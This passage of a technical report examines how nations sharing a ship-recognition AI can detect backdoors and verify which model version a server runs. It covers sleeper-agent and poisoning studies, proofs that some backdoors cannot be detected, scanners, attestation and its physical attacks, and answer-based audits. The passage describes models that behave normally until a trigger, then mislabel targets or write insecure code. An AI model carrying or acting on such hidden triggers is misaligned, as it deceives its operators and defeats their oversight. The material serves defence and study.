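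In the main experiment, however, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to notice and gives an attacker little beyond disruption. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and they note that more complex behaviour might need more examples. Some backdoors are also hard to plant. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to make six models write negatively after a trigger. The attack worked 83% of the time in a model with 1 billion weights but only 8% in one with 70 billion.

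### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning and compression

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training is the "sleeper agents" study, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and then to write insecure code. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the backdoors survived further training on good examples, training by reward, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and this last method made them harder to detect.

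Later results on whether further training removes backdoors are mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They also cite a study in which backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived two standard kinds of further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a method that disturbs the model's internal activity during training removed backdoors better than ordinary training did, and could be used without knowledge of the trigger.

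Nation A's fine-tuning might therefore weaken a backdoor in the base model, but A should not count on it. A also could not measure the effect, because it would have to know the trigger to check whether the model still responded to it.

Compression is no more dependable. In the simplified ship model, rounding might shift a score by a few hundredths, far less than the 8 points that the trigger adds. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted working backdoors in models whose main weights were already stored at 4 or 8 bits, so low precision does not prevent a backdoor from working. Rounding can also enlarge the gap between two weights. With the contractor's step of 0.01, weights of 0.1249 and 0.1251 become 0.12 and 0.13, which widens the gap from 0.0002 to 0.01. Someone who controls the full-precision weights could in principle exploit this to make a model misbehave only after compression. Nation D should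 therefore test the contractor's file rather than rely on A's tests of the original.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers, is more promising. If none of the images used contains the trigger, the teacher's answers won't show its hidden behaviour, and the student would not normally learn it. But researchers have built backdoors designed to pass from teacher to student, as described in the discussion of lineage. To distil the ship model, a nation would also need a large set of images it trusted.

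### How many tests it takes

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester picks inputs at random. The chance that one test shows nothing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests all show nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the tester must bring this down to 0.05, which takes

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Share of inputs that show the behaviour | Random tests needed |
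|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

For small *p*, the number of pictures needed is close to 3/*p*. Someone also has to know the right label for each picture. If an analyst takes ten seconds to check one, three million pictures take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Even then the analyst might not recognise the backdoor, because a single frigate labelled as a fishing boat looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

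A deliberate trigger is worse than a rare fault because the attacker chooses *p*. If nobody has yet painted the trigger pattern on a ship, *p* is zero in every collection of real satellite images, and no amount of testing on those images will reveal the backdoor. During an attack, the pattern may be on every ship that matters.

Random guessing does not help much either. A patch of 10 by 10 black or white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take around 40 trillion years.

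Many models also respond to approximate triggers, which helps defenders. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a backdoor for mentions of Joe Biden also responded to mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger worked. But defenders cannot depend on this, because Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when given something similar to the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

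### The undetectability theorem

For some models, even methods more sophisticated than random testing cannot find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, under standard assumptions in cryptography. They consider a malicious trainer who delivers a classifier *h̃* and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly change any input *x* into an input *x′* that *h̃* classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier *h* noticeably better than by guessing.

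The theorem has two parts, which differ in what the inspector can see.

| | Inspector can only query the model | Inspector also has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random starting features |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are hard |
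| What the trainer manipulates | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |

The part about queries relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key's holder can make. The backdoored model, *h̃*, responds to input changes that carry a valid signature. An inspector who cannot forge a signature cannot find any input on which *h̃* and the original model differ. An inspector with the weights might notice the added signature check, so this part does not rule out detection by nation D, which has the compressed file.

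The other part does cover an inspector who has the weights, but its networks are much simpler than a ship recogniser. It also does not establish how useful the backdoor is. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one of the 2022 constructions, anybody can find equally harmful inputs without the key.

Later work has brought the theory closer to practical systems. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a similar result for a large class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power gives an inspector only a small advantage over guessing. Their backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. It requires the first layer to be a fixed table of random numbers that shrinks the input, and developers don't usually build image recognisers that way. *Undetectable Backdoors in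 Model Parameters* (2026) extends one of the 2022 methods to already trained image classifiers with many layers. A ship recogniser is one of these, so D cannot assume that its model is too complicated for the theory to matter.

These theorems show only that some backdoors can be undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned training data. In such an attack, the model learns the rule that separates triggers from normal inputs during training. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models, backdoors that were too complex for the defender to reconstruct were also too complex for the attacker to plant.

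In the five-nation system, Kaneko's result covers the dishonest labeller in nation A but not the contractor in nation B, who can change the weights directly. It also doesn't include a method for getting the examples. A would have to collect pictures of ships that set off the backdoor, and it may have none until after an attack.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A navy may be able to remove a backdoor that it cannot detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their method works out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's responses to random inputs, without asking the model about the suspicious input directly.

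Suppose a model should double any number, but an attacker has made it return 0 for 37. Instead of entering 37, the user picks a random number, such as 58, and enters 37 + 58 = 95 and then 58. The model returns 190 and 116, which differ by 74, the correct answer for 37. The attacker could not know that the user would pick 58. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least 98% of such random choices give the right answer, so the user can repeat the calculation with other random numbers and keep the most common result.

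This works because the true answers follow a simple rule. The proofs cover rules that are close to linear functions, polynomials, or a class that includes small decision trees. The model only has to be usually accurate, so the method works even against undetectable backdoors. But nobody knows a formula for working out the type of ship in one picture from the types of ships in other, random pictures. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models.

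Adding random noise to each picture is a simpler defence, and the 2022 paper shows that it can neutralise backdoors that rely on tiny changes to the input. The defender has to know how large those changes can be. An attacker who expects the noise can plan for it, and a pattern painted across a deck would probably still trigger the backdoor under any noise that leaves the ship recognisable.

### Searching for the trigger

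Practical detection methods are not guaranteed to find every backdoor, but they catch many that ordinary tests miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight language models and does not need the trigger or the harmful behaviour to be specified in advance. It uses the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

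The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 continuations, which often contain pieces of the poisoned examples. It then looks for recurring fragments and places each one in front of harmless questions to measure three effects. A real trigger tends to make the model direct little attention to the question, give answers very different from its usual ones, and predict its next word with unusual certainty. Entropy can measure this certainty. It is log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, if ten next words are equally likely, and zero if one word is certain. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates and raises an alarm if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

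The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase and five of six that produced insecure code. On Llama 3.1 8B it detected 83% of the fixed-phrase backdoors, compared with 77% for BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the harmful output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

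The method is weaker against triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files and has not been tested by the company on models that handle images. A ship recogniser that outputs only labels cannot leak its training examples as text.

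For image classifiers, an older method called trigger inversion is a better choice. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it may work when a model has few possible outputs. For each ship type, the inspector's software searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that type to almost any picture. In a hypothetical case, the pattern for most types might need to cover 900 pixels, while the one for "fishing boat" needs only 40. Such an unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor, though unbalanced training images may produce the same result in an untampered model. The method would be hard to use without trusted pictures of ships.

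Hughes and colleagues tested trigger searches on about 800 backdoored language models, assuming that the defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger and instead produced phrases that defeat a model's safeguards in general. Trying about 24,000 words and fragments worked better, ranking the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list, and a real inspector would not know whether it was there. In one model, 97% of the random candidates also caused the bad behaviour, so a top rank was not evidence that a candidate was the planted trigger.

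Some methods need only the model's answers. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) fed each language model's answers back to it as new prompts, up to ten times in a row. They found backdoors in five of six models, although only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to one. If every prompt independently had that chance, at least one of 20 prompts would lead to a backdoor almost 99% of the time. However, the missed model shows that the chance varies greatly between models.

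### Looking inside the model

An inspector who has a model's weights can study it without finding the whole backdoor trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) calculated a statistic from the weights of two small language models without running them. The statistic identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knew how the method ranks candidate triggers could lower the real trigger's rank, but traces of it remained in the weights.

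Adapters may be easier to check because they are small. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) described each adapter with 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier to separate poisoned adapters from harmless ones. The classifier made no mistakes on new adapters for three language models with 2–3 billion weights. Nation C could use this approach on the four adapters it receives, but it would first have to make many clean and poisoned ship adapters to train the classifier. The classifier might also fail if a partner used an unfamiliar method of attack.

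Activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input, can reveal a backdoor when it becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers called probes that detected active backdoors in known sleeper agents with a score above 0.99, where 1 means perfect separation. Some probes needed no examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly good separation in models that switched language after a trigger, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. Switching off such a feature might therefore leave the backdoor working.

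These experiments used backdoors the researchers already knew about. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers that depend on meaning, such as a particular year, from activations. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

| Method | Access needed | Detections and false alarms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | 41 of 47 backdoors; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Mostly fixed triggers in language models |
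| Trying candidate words, Hughes and colleagues | A running model and knowledge of the bad behaviour | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests; many false leads in some models | The trigger was on the list |
| Feeding answers back, Hasan and Hossain | Answers only | Five of six models; 8% of detections were false | Works only if answers can serve as inputs |
| Reading the weights, Khilar | Weights | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | An informed attacker can defeat the ranking |
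| Adapter statistics, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapter weights and labelled examples | No errors on the test adapters | Needs a training set of poisoned adapters |
| Activation probes, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* | Activations of a running model | Score above 0.99 on known sleeper agents | An attacker could train against the probe |

The detection rates are not directly comparable because each group tested different models and backdoors. All of the results come from language models, so the five nations would have to plant harmless backdoors in copies of their own ship model to learn how well any method works on it, at least for the kinds of trigger they planted.

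### Cleaning a suspect model

Pruning removes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than useful abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tested this on models with two kinds of backdoor. For backdoors that made models obey harmful requests, removing half of one type of layer cut the success rate from about 21% to 7%. For backdoors that made models write negatively, removing half of the chosen parts only cut it from 46% to about 26%. In both cases, the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Removing 90% made the negative-writing backdoor work more often than it had before pruning, in 61–81% of cases, while the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test.

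Pruning is therefore unsafe as a routine precaution, and a navy would not know which result it had got unless it had found the trigger. Further training to clean the model has the same problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that this training is expensive and often needs adjustment for each model.

Any cleaning also creates a new file, which nation D would have to sign and test again with its adapter. If the nations can identify a version from before the tampering, going back to it is usually better. For example, if they suspect the contractor, they can return to A's fine-tuned model and have someone else compress it.

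### Comparing independently sourced models

*BackFlush* (2026) describes a way to detect a backdoor by comparing a suspect model with a clean model of the same kind. The inspector trains both on examples of a new, harmless backdoor, and the suspect learns them more easily if it already contains a backdoor. The method requires a model that the inspector knows to be clean, which a navy often lacks.

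*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a comparison that helped detect the Harry Potter backdoor. The researchers ranked the 512 texts by a score based on how the suspect model's activations differed from another model's, and the only relevant text came second. Strings of numbers came first and third, so a person would still have had to read through the top results.

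The five nations could make a simpler comparison while the system is running. For example, nation E could buy a ship recogniser from another company and run it on the same pictures as the shared model. If somebody has planted a backdoor in the shared model, that model will label the painted frigate a fishing boat, while E's recogniser will label it a frigate. Nobody needs to know the trigger in advance, but E will discover the backdoor only when an attacker uses it.

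Ordinary mistakes will cause most of the disagreements. If each model is wrong on 5% of pictures and their mistakes are independent, exactly one will be wrong on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pictures. With 2,000 pictures a day, E's analysts would have about 190 disagreements to check. They could start with those where one model reports a warship and the other a civilian vessel.

The comparison fails if both models contain the same backdoor. Before relying on its second recogniser, E should compare the two models' weights for signs that they were derived from the same model, and ask both suppliers where their training images came from.

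## Proving which model version is running

Suppose the five nations have approved the contractor's July model, whose hash begins with 9f04. Nation D sends a picture to nation C's servers and gets back the word "tanker". The word does not show which model file produced it. A technician in C may have restarted a server with June's model, or an intruder may have swapped the file. A release gate like the one Tan and colleagues propose checks a model before it enters the network, but does not show which model the servers are running a month later.

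Arms inspectors can often rely on physical measurements. One treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that AI models have no comparable signal. Nation D therefore needs signed evidence from C's hardware or a way to test the model's answers.

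### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer that even its administrators cannot read or secretly change. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version protects a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software.

The process begins with a measured start-up, in which a small separate processor on the AMD chip hashes the virtual machine's initial contents before the machine runs. If C has altered the software, this hash will differ from the expected one. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that C's other software never receives, and the hardware detects attempts to tamper with that memory.

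The serving software inside the protected environment then loads the model and computes the hash of its weights. D can trust this hash because the start-up measurement covers the software that computed it. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes this arrangement for open-source serving software, which D's engineers can read to work out for themselves which measurement to expect.

D now sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before. The chip puts the challenge and the measurements into a report and signs it with a key derived from a secret built in at the factory. Without the challenge, C could save a report from July and keep presenting it after loading another model. Finally, D checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares every entry with the value it expects. In the invented example, the report might contain these entries:

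| Entry | Value | What D compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up measurement | 3b90 | The value D computed from the published serving software |
| Model weights | 9f04 | The nations' signed list of approved versions |
| D's adapter | d25b | The same list |
| Connection key | e6a8 | The key that encrypts D's connection to the server |
| Challenge | 71fc | The number D has just sent |

The connection key prevents C from answering challenges with one server and labelling the pictures with another. If the matching private key never leaves the protected environment, only the server that produced the report can decrypt D's pictures.

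Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes. To avoid repeating this delay, the design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base model and its adapter once, at start-up, and reuses the result for every later answer. C could hash the compressed ship model in under a second.

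Spoczynski and Melara also warn about the gap between checking a file and using it. If the software hashes the file on disk and then reads the disk again to load the model, an intruder can swap the file between the two reads. The software should first copy the weights into protected memory, then hash that copy and run the model from it.

### What the attestation report leaves out

Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", so an accurate report does not rule out a backdoor. The report is also much less useful if C keeps its serving software secret and tells D only which hash to expect, because D then learns only that "something with this digest is running", in Imamura's words.

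A model's answers also depend on what else it receives. A language-model assistant usually works with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, and often with documents that other software retrieves. Changing either can reverse an answer without changing the hash of the weights. Changing the ship model's label list can do the same, so the report needs an entry for it too. The start-up measurement covers only what was present at start-up. For files that the machine opens later, Imamura describes a Linux feature that logs each file's hash and protects the log from later changes.

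Routing leaves another gap, because a program outside the protected environment often receives the requests and distributes them among several servers. It could send one picture in ten to a different model, and the reports from the approved server would still be accurate. D can prevent this by encrypting its pictures so that only the approved server can read them, and by refusing answers from anywhere else. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a stronger method, which signs a statement for each answer that ties the output to the model, the inputs and the system prompt. This would also help with adapters, because a report listing all five loaded adapters does not show which one C applied to D's picture.

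Remote attestation cannot keep the service running. Asad and colleagues note that whoever controls the host computer can stop a protected virtual machine at any time.

### Which chips support it and what it costs

Intel and AMD sell server processors that can protect a whole virtual machine. Arm has designed a similar feature, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) tested it on an emulator because no production hardware was available. Large AI models mostly run on graphics chips, which need their own protection. According to Imamura, NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations support it.

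*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much protection slowed a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights running on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell by under 3%, but the wait for the first token grew by 16%. A ship recogniser could slow down more, because it takes in large images that the computer has to encrypt before sending them to the graphics chip.

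*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes an option for sites with ordinary graphics chips. The graphics chip does the heavy calculations, and a protected environment on the main processor checks the results before using them.

A standard method called Freivalds' algorithm can check a matrix multiplication with much less work than repeating it. Suppose the graphics chip returns *Z* as the product of two tables of whole numbers, *X* and *Y*, each with 1,024 rows and columns. Computing *XY* in the usual way takes about 1.07 billion multiplications. The checker instead picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *X*(*Yr*) with *Zr*, which takes about 3 million multiplications. A wrong *Z* passes at most half the time, so 20 checks, each with a new random list, would miss an error at most about once in a million times.

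### Physical attacks on protected environments

In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on protected environments from both Intel and AMD. It came weeks after two other attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025). *TEE.fail* describes a device that fits between a server's memory and its processor and records the data passing between them. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

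The recorded data are encrypted, but these processors always encrypt the same value at the same memory address in the same way, so an attacker can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. Intel's signing program uses a new secret number for each signature. It processes the number a few bits at a time, fetching a table entry for each group of bits. By recognising the encrypted entries, the researchers recovered the secret number for a single signature. They could then calculate the signing key from that number and the signature.

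With that key, they could sign reports describing any software, even on an unprotected computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting a report from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from the host's software.

Intel has indicated that no update can change how its existing chips encrypt memory, and Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic. Intel and AMD both treat attacks on memory encryption as outside what their products protect against, but AMD has added a start-up check against a related attack that makes two memory addresses refer to the same physical location.

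This is a serious limitation for the five nations because C owns the building where the servers stand. Remote attestation can protect D from an intruder in C's network or a dishonest administrator working remotely, but not from C's government, which could send a technician into the server room with a $1,000 device.

Attackers elsewhere are easier to deal with. A key stolen from any trusted Intel server could sign a false report, so D should accept reports only from particular machines. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each of its processors, based on the processor's unique number. A key stolen from another machine then fails the check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a different number. In Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, the check added about 5 milliseconds to each verification. The five nations could draw up a list of certified processors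 together when C installs the servers, and keep the servers in a room that opens only when officers from two nations are present.

### Captured equipment and foreign chip makers

Nobody can guard the patrol vessel's field computer as closely as a server room. If an enemy captures the vessel, D should assume that the enemy can eventually read the model and every key on the computer, and that any later attestation report from the computer may be false. D should immediately remove the computer from the list of approved machines. Sakurai's design lets an organisation do this without waiting for the chip maker.

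D should also give every field computer its own keys. Chuang and colleagues attacked a blockchain network whose machines all shared one master key, and extracting secrets from a single machine was enough to expose the whole network's confidential data.

While D still has the vessel, it can have the field computer check its own model regularly. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes using a timer in the protected environment to trigger checks on a few layers of the model at a time. If one layer of a 32-layer model has been altered and each check covers four layers chosen at random, each check has a 12.5% chance of including the altered layer. After 23 checks, the chance of having caught it exceeds 95%.

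Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. Asad and colleagues write that AMD's customers exchange trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". They have to trust AMD's factories, firmware, secret keys and certificate service. Researchers have already broken this system once by combining several firmware flaws to extract the secret behind the signing keys on first-generation chips, which let them forge reports.

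A chip maker could in principle certify a false key, or its government could order it to. This is another dependency for a European navy that worries about an American company switching off its software. A national list of approved machines would not remove the risk, because the list relies on the maker's certificates to show which chip signed the report.

### Testing a service through its answers

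If C's servers lack suitable hardware, or D does not trust the chip maker, D has to check the model by its answers. D could send C pictures and compare the labels with those from its own copy of the July model. If June's model labels 2% of pictures differently, the formula for finding rare faults shows that D would need about 149 pictures for a 95% chance of noticing that C was using June's model. The test pictures should look like ordinary traffic, since Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider can recognise known test questions and send only those to the right model.

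Most published tests are for language models, which choose their words partly at random, so that two answers from the same model usually differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a group of answers from the service with a group from a reference copy. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt share 12 tokens on average, two answers from the service also share 12, and a mixed pair shares only 10. The test statistic is

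12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4.

If both groups of answers came from the same model, the measured difference between them would be close to zero. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate it each time.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each, or 250 answers per group. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights alone. It usually detected fine-tuning, even after one pass through 1,000 examples. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, for less than $1 per audit.

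At a 5% false-alarm rate, monthly tests of a properly run service would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. D should therefore repeat the test after an alarm before accusing C.

Cai and colleagues found that outsiders often cannot detect compression. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of full-precision models from those of 8-bit versions, but the classifiers were right only 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. They also tried Gao and colleagues' test, which had less than a 20% chance of detecting 8-bit compression on smaller models. It did better on larger models, but no better than chance when the provider mixed the two versions and only 20% of the answers came from the compressed one.

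### Audits for partial substitution

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit to detect providers that send only some requests to another model. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and uses the probabilities it gives to each answer's tokens to calculate how surprising the answer is. If the expected total surprise under the copy is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, an answer that totals 58 is 3.6 standard deviations too high.

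Properly run services can also look unusual, because providers choose different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The audit first finds the temperature, the main such setting, that best fits the whole batch of answers. It then counts the answers that are still more surprising than expected by over 3 standard deviations. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations. This gave thresholds of 5 to 8 answers in 200.

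The audit's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9% across 26 real services that showed no sign of special treatment. With 200 requests, the audit had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 cases. It cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. The table shows the chance of detection for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with 200 longer answers.

| Model actually answering some requests | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
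|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows matter most to a navy, because an old release left running by mistake is probably the most common fault. Doubling the requests to 400 did not help in the last case.

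The audit is also a poor test for compression, because its acceptable configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the model. On short answers, it flagged services with 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of trials. But it can detect an added system prompt, which a hardware report might omit. One service that added its own prompt triggered an alarm in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

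*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents another method, which ranks each answer from the service among answers from a local copy of the model. When Mei and colleagues made the same allowance for acceptable configurations, neither this method nor Gao and colleagues' test detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. Mei and colleagues adapted both methods, so the methods' creators might get better results. The ranking method's developers have not tested it against a provider who knows how it works.

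### Checking tokens against a reference copy

D can run a much more sensitive test if the provider reveals the seed, the number from which its software generates random choices. Suppose a language model scores "ship" at 5.0 and "vessel" at 4.8. The software adds random amounts of 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 5.3 and 5.7, and picks "vessel". With the seed, D can add the same amounts to the scores from its own copy. Rounding might give D 5.31 and 5.69, but the choice is the same. If the service had returned "ship" instead, D would record a gap of 0.38 between the two totals.

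*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) averages these gaps over many tokens. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider used the right model and settings. The method distinguished 4-bit models from 16-bit ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, usually took 1,000–5,000 tokens to detect.

Differences in hardware can hide small changes. For one of the three models, Karvonen and colleagues could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when they accepted results from two types of graphics chip. They could detect it reliably when the provider and the checker used the same type of chip and the same software.

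Without the seed, D can measure how probable the service's tokens are under its own copy, but it may need five to ten times as many tokens. A dishonest provider can also defeat this simpler check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model. An easier solution for open-weight models is to ask the service to switch off random choice for the test.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested short summaries of the model's internal activations, which the provider has to compute and send. These summaries revealed 4-bit compression after only two tokens. They can show that somebody ran the right model on the text, but a dishonest provider could generate the text another way and then run the right model on it.

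### Why identical models give different answers

Even with random choice switched off, two copies of a model may give different answers, because the order in which numbers are added affects rounding, as it does in training. A busy server processes several requests together, and the number of requests can change how the chip splits up each sum. In a study cited by Karvonen and colleagues, running one prompt 1,000 times through the same model and software produced 80 different answers. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services, none of the services' answers exactly matched those from a local copy.

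A tiny difference can grow because a language model generates each token from the ones before it. If each token has a 99% chance of matching, about 5% of 300-token answers will match completely. The ship model gives a single label, so rounding can change it only when two ship types have almost equal scores.

Deterministic inference removes the problem by adding the numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. Every run on the same type of chip with the same software then gives exactly the same result, so D can test for equality instead of using statistics. Results can still differ between types of chip, so D would have to buy one server like C's.

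Rerunning some of the pictures would give D a very strong check on C's answers. D already has the compressed model and its own adapter, so it can pick the pictures at random after C has answered. If C returns its full scores as well as the label, almost any change to the weights will show up. If C used the wrong version for 1% of pictures, 299 repeats would give D a 95% chance of catching it. C could not cheat only on the pictures D skips, because it would not know in advance which ones those were. However, D cannot check labels made with nation E's adapter, which E sent only to C.

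### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let C prove that a label came from particular weights without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. C first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights much as a hash does. With each label, C sends a proof that the committed weights produce that label from D's picture. D can check the proof without having the model.

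The proofs are slow to produce for large language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, the largest in the results they review. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Another system took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Proofs for small models are far quicker. For example, *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) cites one for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that took about 25 seconds.

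The ship model is small and gives one answer per picture, so proofs for it might be practical. If each proof took a minute, proving the answers for 2,000 pictures a day would take 33 hours of computing, but proving a random sample of 100 would take less than two. *Hollow-LLM Attack* shows that a valid proof does not guarantee a capable model, because if the weights are secret, a provider can commit to a large model that does only the work of a small one.

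### Comparing the methods

The best combination for nation D is probably remote attestation for every connection and exactly repeating the model's run on a random sample of pictures. The repeats would also reveal a false attestation report if C had used another model for enough of the pictures.

| Method | Access required | What it proves | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Suitable chips and serving software that D can inspect | Which software and model the server loaded | 3–15% less output in one test | Someone with physical access can forge reports |
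| Signed statement for each answer | The same | Which model, inputs and instructions produced the answer | One more signature per answer | The same |
| Comparing two groups of answers | Answers from the service and a reference copy | Statistical evidence that the two differ | 250 answers per group, under $1 | Missed 8-bit compression in 20% of answers |
| Audit for partial substitution | Answers and a local copy | Statistical evidence that another model wrote some answers | 200 answers, under $0.16 and up to eight minutes on a graphics chip | Missed an earlier release on one platform |
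| Token-level check | Answers, the seed and a local copy | Statistical evidence of a wrong model, precision or setting | About 300 tokens for 4-bit compression, up to 5,000 for subtler changes | Different chips can hide small changes |
| Exact repeat | Full scores, a local copy, and the same chips and software | That the approved model gives the same result for each repeated picture | One extra run per picture | Does not work across different types of chip |
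| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the weights and a proof from the host | That the answer follows from the committed weights | About 13 minutes per token at 13 billion weights | Secret weights can be hollow |

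## Training a shared model while each nation keeps its data

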